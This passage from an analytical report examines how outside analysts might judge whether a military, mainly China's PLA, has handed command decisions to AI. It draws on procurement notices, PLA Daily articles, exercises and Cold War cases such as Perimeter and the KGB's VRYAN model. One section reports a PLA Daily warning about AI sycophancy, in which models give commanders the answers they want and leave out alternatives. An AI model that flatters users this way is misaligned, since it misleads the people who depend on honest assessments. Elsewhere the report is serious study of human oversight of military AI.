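| Command posts for a much smaller staff | 40 | 20 | 2 | 33% | Better data systems, a shortage of recruits |
| Refitted command posts without approval consoles | 20 | 4 | 5 | 56% | Officers now approve strikes on another device |
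| Software that releases weapons without waiting for a person | 30 | 3 | 10 | 71% | A reserve mode, or a test range |

The last item needs a precise description because many countries have close-range defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A release function for a ship's guns is therefore weak evidence about who would order a missile strike on an air base. A timer that treats silence as consent would be especially revealing, because it would show that the military had replaced human approval with a human veto. Analysts would be most likely to find one in a detailed technical specification or an acceptance test, for example as a requirement that the system send the order if nobody responds within 30 seconds.

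CSET's published work describes no purchase of this kind. Probasco and colleagues describe no request for automatic weapon release in a command system or for the removal of human approval. Several requests come closest, but each has a more ordinary explanation.

The system for controlling more than 80 aircraft would need a lot of automation, since a small staff could not steer them all by hand. But a person could still approve each attack, and some of the aircraft may only carry cameras or relay messages. The Decoder also reports that the PLA is developing swarms of drones that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. This is good evidence that the PLA wants autonomous weapons, but not that AI would command them.

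A request for another control system mentions feedback on "human or agent scheduling" in a description of simulation models. The phrase may mean that either a person or a software agent could assign the tasks. If so, it would be a direct sign that the PLA is trying out both arrangements, though the agent may assign tasks only in exercises.

The ship software from the 2021 study matches the third row of the table because it was meant to let a commander operate with fewer people. But it was intended for use after casualties, when the ship would have fewer people anyway, and an officer would still be in command.

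The clearest request for automatic action came from some PLA units that wanted software to collect data on network activity and take defensive action when it discovered a vulnerability. Using it may delegate a tactical decision, if a person would otherwise have chosen the response. However, companies have similar reasons to automate their own network defences, and the request is almost no evidence of whether a person or an AI would decide to fire a missile.

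Finding no public notice of a more revealing purchase should reassure a rival only slightly. Suppose that half of the militaries that delegate command to AI would buy the necessary function from a contractor, that nine in ten of those would keep the purchase secret, and that analysts would find every public notice. Analysts would then find a notice for only 5 of every 100 delegating militaries. Even if militaries that don't delegate never published such a notice, finding none would lower the probability of delegation only from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

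Analysts could still make better use of the public notices by counting how often "human in the loop" appears each year in requests for command software. This would be fairly easy, since the phrase is already among the keywords that McFaul and colleagues use to find AI purchases. A decline would not prove that the PLA was giving up human approval, because units might have stopped writing down a requirement that every supplier already knew. But if one unit kept the phrase in its requests for training software and dropped it from those for missile batteries, analysts would know to read the missile battery requests first.

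## What a military writes and rehearses

Armed forces have to tell their officers who is supposed to decide. They do this in newspapers, textbooks and secret journals, and officers then practise it in exercises. In China, contributors to PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, write more and more often that a human commander has the final say over AI. That may describe how the PLA works, or only how its leaders want it to look.

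### Human command in PLA Daily

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. He narrowed them to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Communist Party control. The number that explicitly gave the human commander final authority over operations involving AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number that mentioned AI, unmanned systems or "intelligentisation", the PLA's word for basing warfare on AI, rose from 967 to 2,513.

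Assertions of human authority therefore grew 3.4-fold while coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. If the assertions had only kept pace with coverage, there would have been 117 in 2025 instead of 153, so the growth in coverage does not explain the other 36. Even this may overstate the change, because articles that link AI specifically to command, where a writer has most reason to mention the commander's authority, roughly tripled. If they exactly tripled, the assertion became only about 13 percent more common among them. Most of the increase probably comes from the newspaper's growing interest in AI and command.

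Lim searched the full text of each article for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human, with wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and Lim warns that the numbers measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways. Such a search might also count an article that describes the human in the loop as a stage the PLA will leave behind.

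The count also doesn't distinguish human approval from human veto. Lim describes articles in which commanders move from being in the loop to on the loop and then out of it. They delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene, which is only a veto.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentisation, and 40 mentioned military decision-making as a use for AI. Some contributors expected AI to improve human decisions at first, then to write whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally to dominate decisions on the battlefield. Others insisted that humans would remain in charge for the foreseeable future.

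Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders. This is compatible with Takagi's finding if the enthusiasts were writing about a distant future. But Lim gives no count of articles that predict AI dominance, so it is unclear how far they offset the 153 articles that affirm human authority.

Even the PLA's official position would allow it to delegate a lot to AI. A PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 said that AI must remain a "tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). It also favoured a model in which humans plan and AI executes, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). Under that model, a general could plan to destroy the air defences around a port and leave an AI system to choose which radar to attack, when, and with what. The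 PLA would then have delegated every tactical decision in the operation.

### Three explanations for the repetition

The simplest explanation is that the PLA means what its newspaper, PLA Daily, prints. Lim prefers a more cautious explanation, which he calls institutional commitment. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that runs the armed forces, and prints nothing without authorisation. Its articles therefore show which position the institution has repeatedly approved and chosen not to revise, whatever individual officers believe. A third possibility is that officers already rely on AI too much and the leadership is trying to correct them.

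All three explanations predict the rise that Lim found, so the count alone can't distinguish between them. As AI spreads through the PLA, a sincere leadership has to explain the rule to more officers, a committed institution attaches the usual sentence to more articles, and a worried leadership has more behaviour to warn against.

The PLA would more likely be sincere if it had committed resources to its principle, for example by buying software that won't send an order until an officer approves it, or by promoting officers who reject bad recommendations. Secret regulations with the same requirement would be even stronger evidence, because the PLA doesn't write them to impress foreigners. If the public wording stayed the same while secret manuals allowed more and more exceptions, that would suggest the PLA was committed to little more than the wording.

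A military that is trying to correct a problem should complain about it more specifically. The PLA's recent treatment of fabricated data is an example. According to Lim, the Chinese term for data fabrication appeared in PLA Daily six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "fabricated training results". Commanders rarely write rules against things nobody does, so a rule that punished officers for approving AI recommendations unread would be good evidence that some of them do it, and better evidence than many articles about the irreplaceable human commander.

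The closest thing to such a complaint appeared on 9 June 2026, when PLA Daily warned that AI models tend to give users the answers they want, even when those answers are wrong (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The newspaper called this a "severe threat" at a time when generative AI was rapidly entering command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. It said a flattering model could confirm choices commanders had already made and leave out the alternatives.

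When a model endorses a plan the commander already favours, the effect is almost the opposite of automation bias. Suppose a general favours a landing on the northern beach and asks a model to assess the idea. The model praises it and he gives the order. He made the decision and the model only encouraged him, but the records show the two in full agreement, just as they would if he accepted whatever the model proposed. An outsider who saw how often they agreed could easily conclude that the AI was in charge.

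The warning slightly supports the correction theory, since it treats reliance on these models as a present problem. But as Liu reports it, the article describes a general risk rather than an incident in a particular unit, and a careful military might publish the same warning before anything had gone wrong.

The absence of a more specific complaint is not very reassuring either. Lim found about 340 articles that linked AI to training data or data quality, and a growing number about false reporting, but none that said officers frightened by Xi's purges might falsify the data that military AI depends on. He thinks this may be impossible to print because it would blame Xi's campaign. If so, the newspaper may also be unable to report that frightened officers protect themselves by approving whatever the software recommends.

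Foreigners also have less unofficial material to compare with the newspaper. Chinese rules that took effect on 1 March 2025 restrict what internet users may publish about the armed forces, including images, maps and troop movements, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #1* (2025).

The PLA can easily repeat that commanders decide, whether or not it is true, so one more article saying so is almost no evidence either way. A change of wording would be more informative. If PLA Daily kept writing about AI and command but stopped mentioning the commander's final authority, the omission would probably be deliberate after eight years of repetition.

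### Secret articles from the Warsaw Pact

Articles that a military writes only for its own officers are more useful. During the Cold War, for example, the CIA obtained and translated secret journals in which officers of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, discussed automating "troop control", their term for command. Their computers did calculations and had nothing like today's AI, but the officers explained fairly clearly what the machines did and who made the decisions.

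*Automation and Mechanization of Control* (1977), an article by a deputy chief of the Polish General Staff that the CIA circulated, describes the ODER-NEISSE exercise of 1969. An army with divisions from four allied countries rehearsed an offensive 250 kilometres deep, at first without weapons of mass destruction and after three days with them. Its staff sent problems to three computer centres equipped with Minsk-22M machines. The computers compared the strength of the two sides, planned marches, forecast radioactive contamination and calculated which variant of a nuclear strike would be most effective.

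They solved 232 problems, 70 percent of them before the simulated fighting began. Comparing the two sides took 30 to 40 minutes, a third of the time needed by hand. Calculating how many missiles and nuclear weapons to assign to each target was three to six times faster than when an officer used printed tables.

The slow part was getting data to the computers and back. Staff filled in forms, punched the data on to paper tape and took the tape to be enciphered and transmitted, and the answer returned by the same route. The computers accounted for only a sixth of the total time, so faster ones could have saved no more than that. A program for moving anti-aircraft missile units took about four hours, so it was of little use once the fighting had started. Some officers thought a special slide rule could have replaced the program for forecasting losses.

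The Polish general stressed that the computers had solved "not qualitative but quantitative problems". Their results helped officers evaluate decisions that the officers still had to make, which is decision support. A foreign analyst who had seen only the sentence about the best variant of a nuclear strike might have reached a much more frightening conclusion.

An East German general described the exercises YUG-76, SEVER-77 and YUG-78 in an article that the CIA translated as *From the Experience of Using Computer Equipment in the Control of Troops* (1980). By then, comparing the two sides took two to five minutes per variant, though this figure may leave out steps that the Polish figure included. Until shortly before, helicopters or vehicles had carried data to the stationary computers and brought back the answers, which often arrived too late. Many staff officers were still poorly trained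 to use the computers.

The East German article also records a small shift in who used the results. In earlier air-defence exercises, the programs mainly served the staff running the exercise, who used them to check decisions that commanders had already made. In the latest ones, results such as the lowest altitude that radar could cover went straight to the responsible chief before he decided. Nobody could have seen this change from outside, because the same machines were doing the same calculations.

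Secret articles have biases too, because officers who run a new system want to report success. The Polish general judged the results positively overall, which makes his complaints about slow links and excessive paperwork more credible. He also had reason to be accurate, because he was writing for colleagues who would have to use such equipment.

Such articles can also arrive late. The Polish article appeared in 1970, and the CIA circulated its translation in 1977. The East German one took only a year. In the 1970s, a seven-year-old description of a computer centre might still have been roughly right, but a description of a military's AI that old would probably cover software the military had since replaced several times.

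### Behaviour to look for in an exercise

Observers can learn more from exercises than from articles if they can watch the right behaviour. Staff size is the easiest sign to see but among the least reliable, because new technology can enlarge a headquarters as well as shrink it. At ODER-NEISSE, automation added 23 people at army level and seven in each division to prepare data and look after the machines. A smaller staff may only mean that software has taken over the data work, as with Maven. The evidence for delegation is stronger if a headquarters keeps its planners but no longer assigns anyone to review proposed strikes.

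Whether commanders override the system is more revealing, but only if the system is sometimes wrong. The people running an exercise can ensure this by planting mistakes. Suppose they include 20 unsound proposals, such as an attack on a hospital or on friendly troops, among a total of 400. One headquarters rejects 17 of the 20 and eight sound proposals, so it accepts 94 percent overall. Another rejects only one unsound proposal and accepts nearly 100 percent. The acceptance rates are similar, but the first headquarters caught 85 percent of the planted mistakes and the second caught 5 percent, so the second has effectively delegated its decisions, regardless of its formal rules.

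A foreign observer rarely knows which of the AI's proposals were unsound. He might find out from a stolen evaluation, or from a military journal article that criticises a unit for missing planted mistakes. Even if he never sees the results, evidence that a military plants mistakes to test its officers would suggest that it cares whether they check the AI's proposals.

Finally, analysts can look at how a force responds when something stops working. Exercises often simulate such losses, with umpires declaring a headquarters destroyed or a computer out of action. The response to either loss alone is ambiguous, but the two together can distinguish delegation to AI from predelegation to junior officers, as the table shows.

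| Arrangement | Headquarters officers are cut off | AI system is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Attacks stop until deputies take over | Attacks continue, more slowly |
| Human approval | Attacks stop until deputies take over | Attacks pause, then continue with plans made by hand |
| Human veto or no review | Attacks continue | Attacks stop until people take over |
| Captains with predelegated authority, no AI | Attacks continue | Attacks continue |

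In an exercise, a force that has delegated its decisions to a machine carries on when umpires remove its officers and stops when they cut off its software. A force run by a fixed automatic rule would do the same, since the rule also needs a computer. Captains who use software only to aim their weapons would also have to stop without it, even though they make all the decisions themselves. The test therefore works best when the umpires cut off only the system that proposes targets and leave the aiming software running.

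Outsiders with a suitable receiver can sometimes detect jamming during an exercise and notice when a headquarters stops transmitting. But they may not know whether the umpires also left a deputy in charge.

### The virtual commander and newer Chinese tests

At first sight, the PLA seems to have rehearsed delegating command completely to AI. In 2024, news spread of a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. According to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, it held supreme command in computer war games involving all branches of the PLA, and no human commander took part in the decisions.

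Chinese researchers built a virtual commander because the PLA wants to run its war plans through many simulations but has few senior commanders, and they are busy, as CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* explains. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, present the system as a way to simulate a human commander's thinking so that experiments can run without a person in the loop. The developers keep it in a laboratory, and Chen notes that only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

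The virtual commander is weak evidence of delegation, because a military that never intended to delegate a real decision would have the same use for a simulated general. The research would still make delegation easier if the PLA later wanted it. If the virtual commander ever gave real orders, outsiders might find it as hard to recognise as Cicero, because its developers designed it to imitate a human, including human flaws.

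Instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff College did something similar when they used a language model as a virtual higher headquarters in a large exercise, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). This was a classroom exercise, so the model's role in it is very little evidence of who would command American officers in a war. A Chinese analyst could still describe it, almost accurately, as American officers practising under the command of an AI.

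Analysts should also avoid counting one institution's enthusiasm for AI twice. *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a PLA Daily article by Rong and Hu, discusses war and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. Rong and Hu both belong to the college that built the virtual commander, and Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Their article and the war games may reflect the college's research interests more than the PLA's plans.

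A test reported in April 2026 was closer to real command. Researchers linked to the PLA and the National University of Defense Technology built an AI "chief of staff" for battalion commanders that combines a language model with live battlefield maps. In a simulated amphibious landing, they compared it with five military experts with an average of 12 years' service, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*. With the system, the command team went from observing to acting 43 percent faster.

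Press accounts of the test differ on whether the system recommended an action or took it. During the landing, it detected an enemy armoured unit and flagged that the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown. Digi24 reports that it then recommended sending reconnaissance units to find the reserves. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says that it assigned the units automatically. Only automatic assignment would amount to delegation. A recommendation fits better with the description of the system as a chief of staff and with The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which says the system is meant to assist commanders.

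The researchers also disrupted communications, and the system still retrieved important data with more than 90 percent accuracy. This test measured data retrieval and did not show what the battalion would have done if its commander had been out of contact. The developers acknowledge that the system has difficulty with new commanders because it has no record of their past decisions. This also suggests that the tool was built around a human commander and his habits.

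All of these accounts are based on reports in the South China Morning Post, and coverage of Chinese technical papers can be badly wrong. In *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, Yuxuan Jia examined an earlier story in that newspaper about researchers who had supposedly tested a military AI on commercial language models. She concluded that the military AI didn't exist and that the researchers had only asked a chatbot a question.

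Field exercises are harder to dismiss because real equipment takes part. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes one in which a system from the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco carried out nearly the whole sequence of an attack: it sent out drones, tracked targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing data and carried out follow-up strikes. The description doesn't mention whether an officer approved the plan before the data went to the guns, so the exercise shows that software can do the staff work for a strike but doesn't show who decides whether to strike.

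Outsiders have little evidence of how far a military has delegated command to AI beyond what it writes and rehearses. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that they lack the reliable information needed to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. It also reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, but still a distant one.

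### Why rehearsal may differ from war

Rehearsals matter more to the PLA than to most large militaries because it hasn't fought a war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. CNAS's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019) treats AI wargaming as one response to this lack of experience, and FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) describes simulation and AI-driven planning as a substitute for combat. But a military may delegate more or less to AI in an exercise than it would in a war.

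An exercise can show more or less delegation to AI than a military would use in war. In a simulation, mistakes kill no one, so researchers can give a virtual commander authority that no general would give it in wartime. In a live exercise, safety rules for ammunition may require a person to approve every shot, but commanders might drop that rule on the first day of a war.

Technical conditions also change. Five Soviet colonels made this point in 1968 in *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues, 1976), part of another secret debate that the CIA translated. They were responding to a general who wanted to equip field headquarters with civilian Minsk-22 computers. His evidence came from a system called OPYT, which had performed well in the Leningrad Military District and solved certain problems 3.1 times faster than officers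 could by hand.

The colonels pointed out that OPYT had relied mainly on leased telephone lines, with little traffic and calculations done on a schedule. Existing wire links garbled about one character in 1,000, and radio links at least one in 100. The longest input forms at ODER-NEISSE ran to 3,000 characters, so such a form would have arrived with about three errors by wire and at least 30 by radio. A single error could spoil the calculation. In exercises, staff could read messages back by hand or send them three times, but the colonels doubted there would be time or people for this in combat.

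Faster calculation also wouldn't have helped much while staffs still collected reports by hand. An army staff took up to two or three hours to gather a full picture after a massed nuclear strike, but an American Lance missile stayed at its launch position for only 20 to 25 minutes. According to the colonels' own model, automating only the calculations would shorten the whole command process by 16 percent. Several of them wanted a more expensive, purpose-built system, so they had a reason to dwell on OPYT's faults. But their argument was specific, and nobody in the debate claimed that wartime links would be as good as leased telephone lines.

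If a headquarters relies on AI in exercises with perfect communications links, a foreign observer may conclude that it has delegated its decisions. In a war, jamming and false data could force the same staff to go back to maps and radios and make the decisions themselves. Or the staff might be so overwhelmed that they approved everything the software could still produce. The exercise wouldn't show which was more likely.

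The PLA's command structure adds another uncertainty because each unit has both a military commander and a political commissar. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, expect this to create a risk of disagreement and confusion in combat and to slow the PLA's responses. The two officers may have time to agree on a plan in an exercise, but under fire they might settle an argument by accepting an AI's recommendation, since neither would have to give in to the other. That would shift effective authority to the AI without any change in the rules, though this is only a guess about how they would behave.

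Exercise results may also be false. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates and evaluation reports among the effects of corruption in the PLA. The Central Military Commission has warned about fabricated results, which suggests that its leaders consider the problem serious. An officer who fears for his career has good reason to report that his staff checked every recommendation and caught every planted mistake. A foreign intelligence service that stole his report might believe false claims he wrote for his superiors.

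## How well intelligence services have judged foreign automation

No intelligence service is publicly known to have estimated how far a rival had delegated command to AI and then learned the truth. The closest cases are Soviet, because Soviet officers gave interviews as the Cold War ended and the United States has declassified some of its assessments. The Soviet systems were much simpler than today's AI, but American analysts similarly had to work out from abroad what part a machine played in decisions about war.

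### Soviet cybernetics in the 1960s

Cybernetics is the study of how machines and living things use information to control what they do. Soviet writers at first attacked it as a hostile Western idea, and libraries withdrew the book that had made it famous, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. According to an article in Nautilus, the Soviet Union secretly began to pursue military computing while condemning the West for doing so. A foreign analyst who trusted the Soviet press would have missed this work.

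The official Soviet line then reversed, and in 1961 a Communist Party congress declared cybernetics one of the major tools for building communism. Some Americans took this ambition very seriously. Donald Malcolm, an organisational theorist, thought that if any country achieved a fully integrated economy run on cybernetic principles, the Soviet Union would do so before the United States. In October 1962 John J. Ford of the CIA was briefing Robert F. Kennedy and other senior officials on the "serious threat" from the Soviet commitment to cybernetics when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the meeting.

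Part of the alarm concerned a national computer network that would help Moscow to run the planned economy. The Soviet Union never built it.

The CIA's written study of Soviet artificial intelligence was less alarming than the briefing. It dates from September 1964, according to The Black Vault's *CIA Scientific Intelligence Reports on Artificial Intelligence Research in the USSR*, and the agency released it in 2018. The CIA relied mainly on Soviet publications and judged that Soviet research on pattern recognition, machine learning and how machines could search for solutions compared favourably with American work, while research on machines that could plan was at a very early stage. It thought that better machine decisions in economic or strategic planning would obviously help a "relatively monolithic system" like the Soviet one, but wrote that the field's potential could be "only dimly seen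 and not evaluated at present".

According to the study, about 1,000 specialists met in Moscow in June 1962 to discuss the philosophy of cybernetics. Viktor Glushkov, a leading Ukrainian researcher, argued that a machine could be smarter than one person or even a group, but not smarter than human society as a whole. The CIA saw the debate as a rare example of intellectual freedom in the Soviet Union, which was more sensible than seeing it as preparation for replacing the general staff with machines.

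The study left out conventional digital computers and direct computer control of processes. That was reasonable for a study of artificial intelligence, but it made the study the wrong source for a reader interested in command. The computers in the translated Warsaw Pact articles, for example, were conventional ones that helped officers with calculations. In a later review, with information up to June 1966, the CIA described the Soviet cybernetics programme as evolving gradually under central supervision, with similar programmes in some allied countries and, to a lesser extent, in China.

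Those who raised the alarm about Soviet cybernetics had treated the government's ambitions as a forecast. They had little other evidence, because the Soviet Union published its hopes for the field but kept its military computing secret. Anyone who reads PLA theorists on intelligent warfare today faces the same problem.

American analysts had a much more specific picture by the time of *Soviet Command and Control for Warfighting*, a secret CIA talk apparently from the early 1980s. The speaker said that Soviet automation had gone furthest in air defence and in the missile defences around Moscow. Soviet technology lagged behind American technology, but the Soviets made up for much of this by fielding what they had quickly and systematically. He expected automation to make Soviet forces more responsive to central direction. He also doubted that field commanders would be allowed to depart from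 central plans early in a war, or that lower headquarters could cope if they lost contact with the centre. He was judging who would hold authority, and he did not assume that more computers meant more decisions by computers.

### Perimeter and the test of 13 November 1984

The Soviet leadership also worried about losing contact, particularly if an American strike killed the few people who could order retaliation. Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to solve this problem.

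On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Nearly nine years later, Blair (1993) explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that they were part of a test of this system. Bruce Blair, a nuclear specialist at the Brookings Institution, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had corroborated key details.

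According to Blair, the system worked as follows:

1. The Soviet General Staff activated a special radio station near Moscow by sending it a message that contained part of the codes needed to launch nuclear missiles.
2. Electronic devices at the station checked for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they detected both, the station formed a launch order, complete with codes, and sent it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
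4. Rockets at those sites recorded the order and launched themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they transmitted it to nuclear missiles across the country.
5. The missiles fired without any action by their local crews.

In the test, the station sent the order to one communications rocket, which relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

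Blair called this a doomsday machine, but his description includes people at two stages. The General Staff had to activate the system first, so a surprise attack that killed all its members before they could send the message would not have triggered it. A small team also had to be at the radio station to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". Blair does not say whether the team could refuse. If they could, they held something close to predelegated authority. If they only kept the equipment running, the final decision was automatic, based on sensor readings and a fixed rule.

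Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether those sensors were ever deployed. In 1995 the American contractor BDM completed a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with senior officers, analysts and arms-industry specialists. Burr and Savranskaya published it with a summary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The interviewees described communications rockets that people could launch manually, and a proposed automatic trigger that would respond to the light, shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear explosion. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the automatic trigger had been deployed, to be switched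 on only in a crisis.

Both sides accept that the Soviet Union worked on the rockets, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) lists the missile part of the system as "probably operational". This is not independent confirmation, because John Hines directed the BDM study and his thesis draws on the same interviews. Danilevich's colleagues regarded him as perhaps the most credible authority on Soviet strategy as seen from the General Staff, but the others may have known more about the equipment. Alternatively, he may have been describing a system that was always switched on, while they were describing one for emergencies.

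The test flights could not have shown whether a colonel or a sensor would launch the rocket in a real war. The flights would have looked the same in either case, so their likelihood ratio as evidence for the automatic trigger is about 1. Even if American trackers had followed both missiles and intercepted the radio signal between them, they would have learned only that a rocket could relay a launch order.

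American intelligence's assessment of the test at the time is not public. Blair writes that it "seemed to be an unremarkable test", but he does not say who thought so, and the officials who helped him obviously knew a good deal by 1993. A secret report from 1990 says that if Soviet leaders failed to authorise retaliation in the early 1980s, their arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless". This is hard to reconcile with a working Perimeter, but it doesn't show that American intelligence had missed the system, because the government has blacked out parts of the passage and most of the period it covers came before the test.

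Blair also notes that American commanders had standing authority to order nuclear retaliation in similar circumstances, at least from the 1950s to the mid-1980s. Both countries had worried about losing their leaders, but the United States relied more on trusted officers and the Soviet Union more on equipment. An American analyst who assumed the Soviets would choose the American solution would have looked for predelegation to generals and could have missed the rockets.

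### Able Archer 83 and the two estimates of 1984

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the report that called the arsenal helpless, was written to examine whether Soviet leaders in the early 1980s really feared an American surprise attack, and how American intelligence had judged the question. To write it, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

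The most dangerous moment may have come from 7 to 11 November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year it included new procedures and messages that took NATO forces, on paper, from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet reaction was far stronger than in earlier years. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, the Soviets suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

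American commanders saw only parts of this as it happened. The suspension of flights did not seem strange at first because it overlapped with the October Revolution holiday. It had lasted nearly a week before anyone noticed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. Leonard Perroots, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. The Advisory Board considered this the right decision but a lucky one, because nobody had told him what the Soviet alert might mean.

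Analysts did not consider the whole pattern until May 1984, in a special estimate for senior officials. By then they knew of unusually large exercises, new missile deployments and orders to Soviet intelligence officers to look for signs of an American first strike. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and that the talk of war was mainly propaganda meant to discredit American policy. A second estimate in August repeated this judgement in almost the same words.

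Between the two estimates, the CIA's director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a very different assessment, written by the staff responsible for warning of attack. Casey noted that the Soviet measures were expensive. Moscow had stopped sending army trucks to help with the harvest, kept soldiers on duty longer and converted tractor factories to make tanks. A government that only wanted to frighten Western voters could have made speeches instead, at much lower cost. This argument from costly signals was the best that anyone in Washington made at the time.

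British officials were also more worried than the Americans. The Foreign Office was sure something was wrong, and its ambassador raised the matter at the State Department. The official who briefed the department for the meeting told the Advisory Board that he had designed his account to "discourage the British".

### VRYAN's score for Soviet strength

Much of the explanation came later from human sources such as Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who defected to Britain in 1985 and brought documents about the search for signs of an attack. By 1987 American intelligence had also learned of a KGB computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The KGB used the same name for the worldwide effort to collect warning signs.

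KGB specialists had developed the model in the 1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power between the two countries. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess this balance without a computer. The model combined a very large number of weighted military, political and economic factors, based on those the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy.

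The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The Advisory Board reports how the KGB interpreted the scores:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a passage whose source is still secret, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks.

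Because the scale was relative, growth in American power could lower the score without any Soviet decline. If the figures behaved as simple percentages, growth of 12.5 percent would have taken the score from 45 to 40. The United States was then in the middle of a large military build-up.

The model also could not test the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it became superior enough. The computer calculated how far behind the Soviet Union was, and the analysts treated that gap as a danger of war because of their assumption. If the assumption was wrong, even a perfectly accurate score would have been a poor warning.

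Some of the information collected for VRYAN was also very weak. Moscow wanted reports of anything that might point to war preparations, including unusual activity at banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Officers in London increasingly doubted that an attack was coming, but they reported what they had been told to look for. Headquarters praised them for reporting a local campaign for blood donors. They also sent a British newspaper story about a missile exercise as an urgent cable. Such reports usually reached Moscow without their sources or context, so headquarters could easily think they confirmed what it already feared.

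The Advisory Board wrote that the extent to which VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking was "not clear", though it thought Soviet leaders' reliance on the model was probably a major factor in their fear of attack. It suggested that a calculation might have appealed to them because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers. The Board found no link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. The claim about a pre-emptive attack below 40 therefore looks more like one source's expectation than a standing order.

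On this evidence, VRYAN was a decision-support system. It never had authority to launch anything, and a Soviet spokesman could have truthfully said that humans made every decision about nuclear war. But a leader who believed the score might have felt he had no choice. If the Politburo had really committed itself to attack when the score reached 40, it would have adopted a fixed, automatic rule for people to carry out.

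Outsiders had almost no chance of detecting the model from Soviet behaviour, because frightened leaders could be expected to issue alerts, give harsh speeches and order a watch on blood banks with or without a computer. Even the analysts who took the fear seriously in 1984 attributed it to American missiles and budgets. They were probably right about much of the cause, but they did not know that a computer was sending the Politburo a number that kept getting worse.

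### Was the fear real?

The Advisory Board's verdict on the 1984 estimates holds only if the fear was genuine. The Board had good evidence that it was, including secret speeches, expensive, hidden changes in readiness, and reports from several human sources. Burr and Savranskaya report that nearly all the former officials in the BDM study later said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike.

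Some evidence points the other way. American intelligence detected none of the large-scale mobilisation that it expected before a major war. The KGB's own officers in London did not believe an attack was imminent. In 1989 the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, looked back at the episode and thought that "the failing here was not grave". Former officials who describe their own side as frightened are also explaining why it built so many weapons.

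The Board called its account a plausible interpretation and admitted that it could not easily gauge how deep the fear had been. But its criticism of the 1984 analysts holds even if their conclusion was right, because they stated firmly what Soviet leaders did not think after acknowledging that they lacked good information about those leaders' thinking.

### Why the judgements went wrong

| Case | What Americans saw | What they concluded | What emerged later |
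|---|---|---|---|
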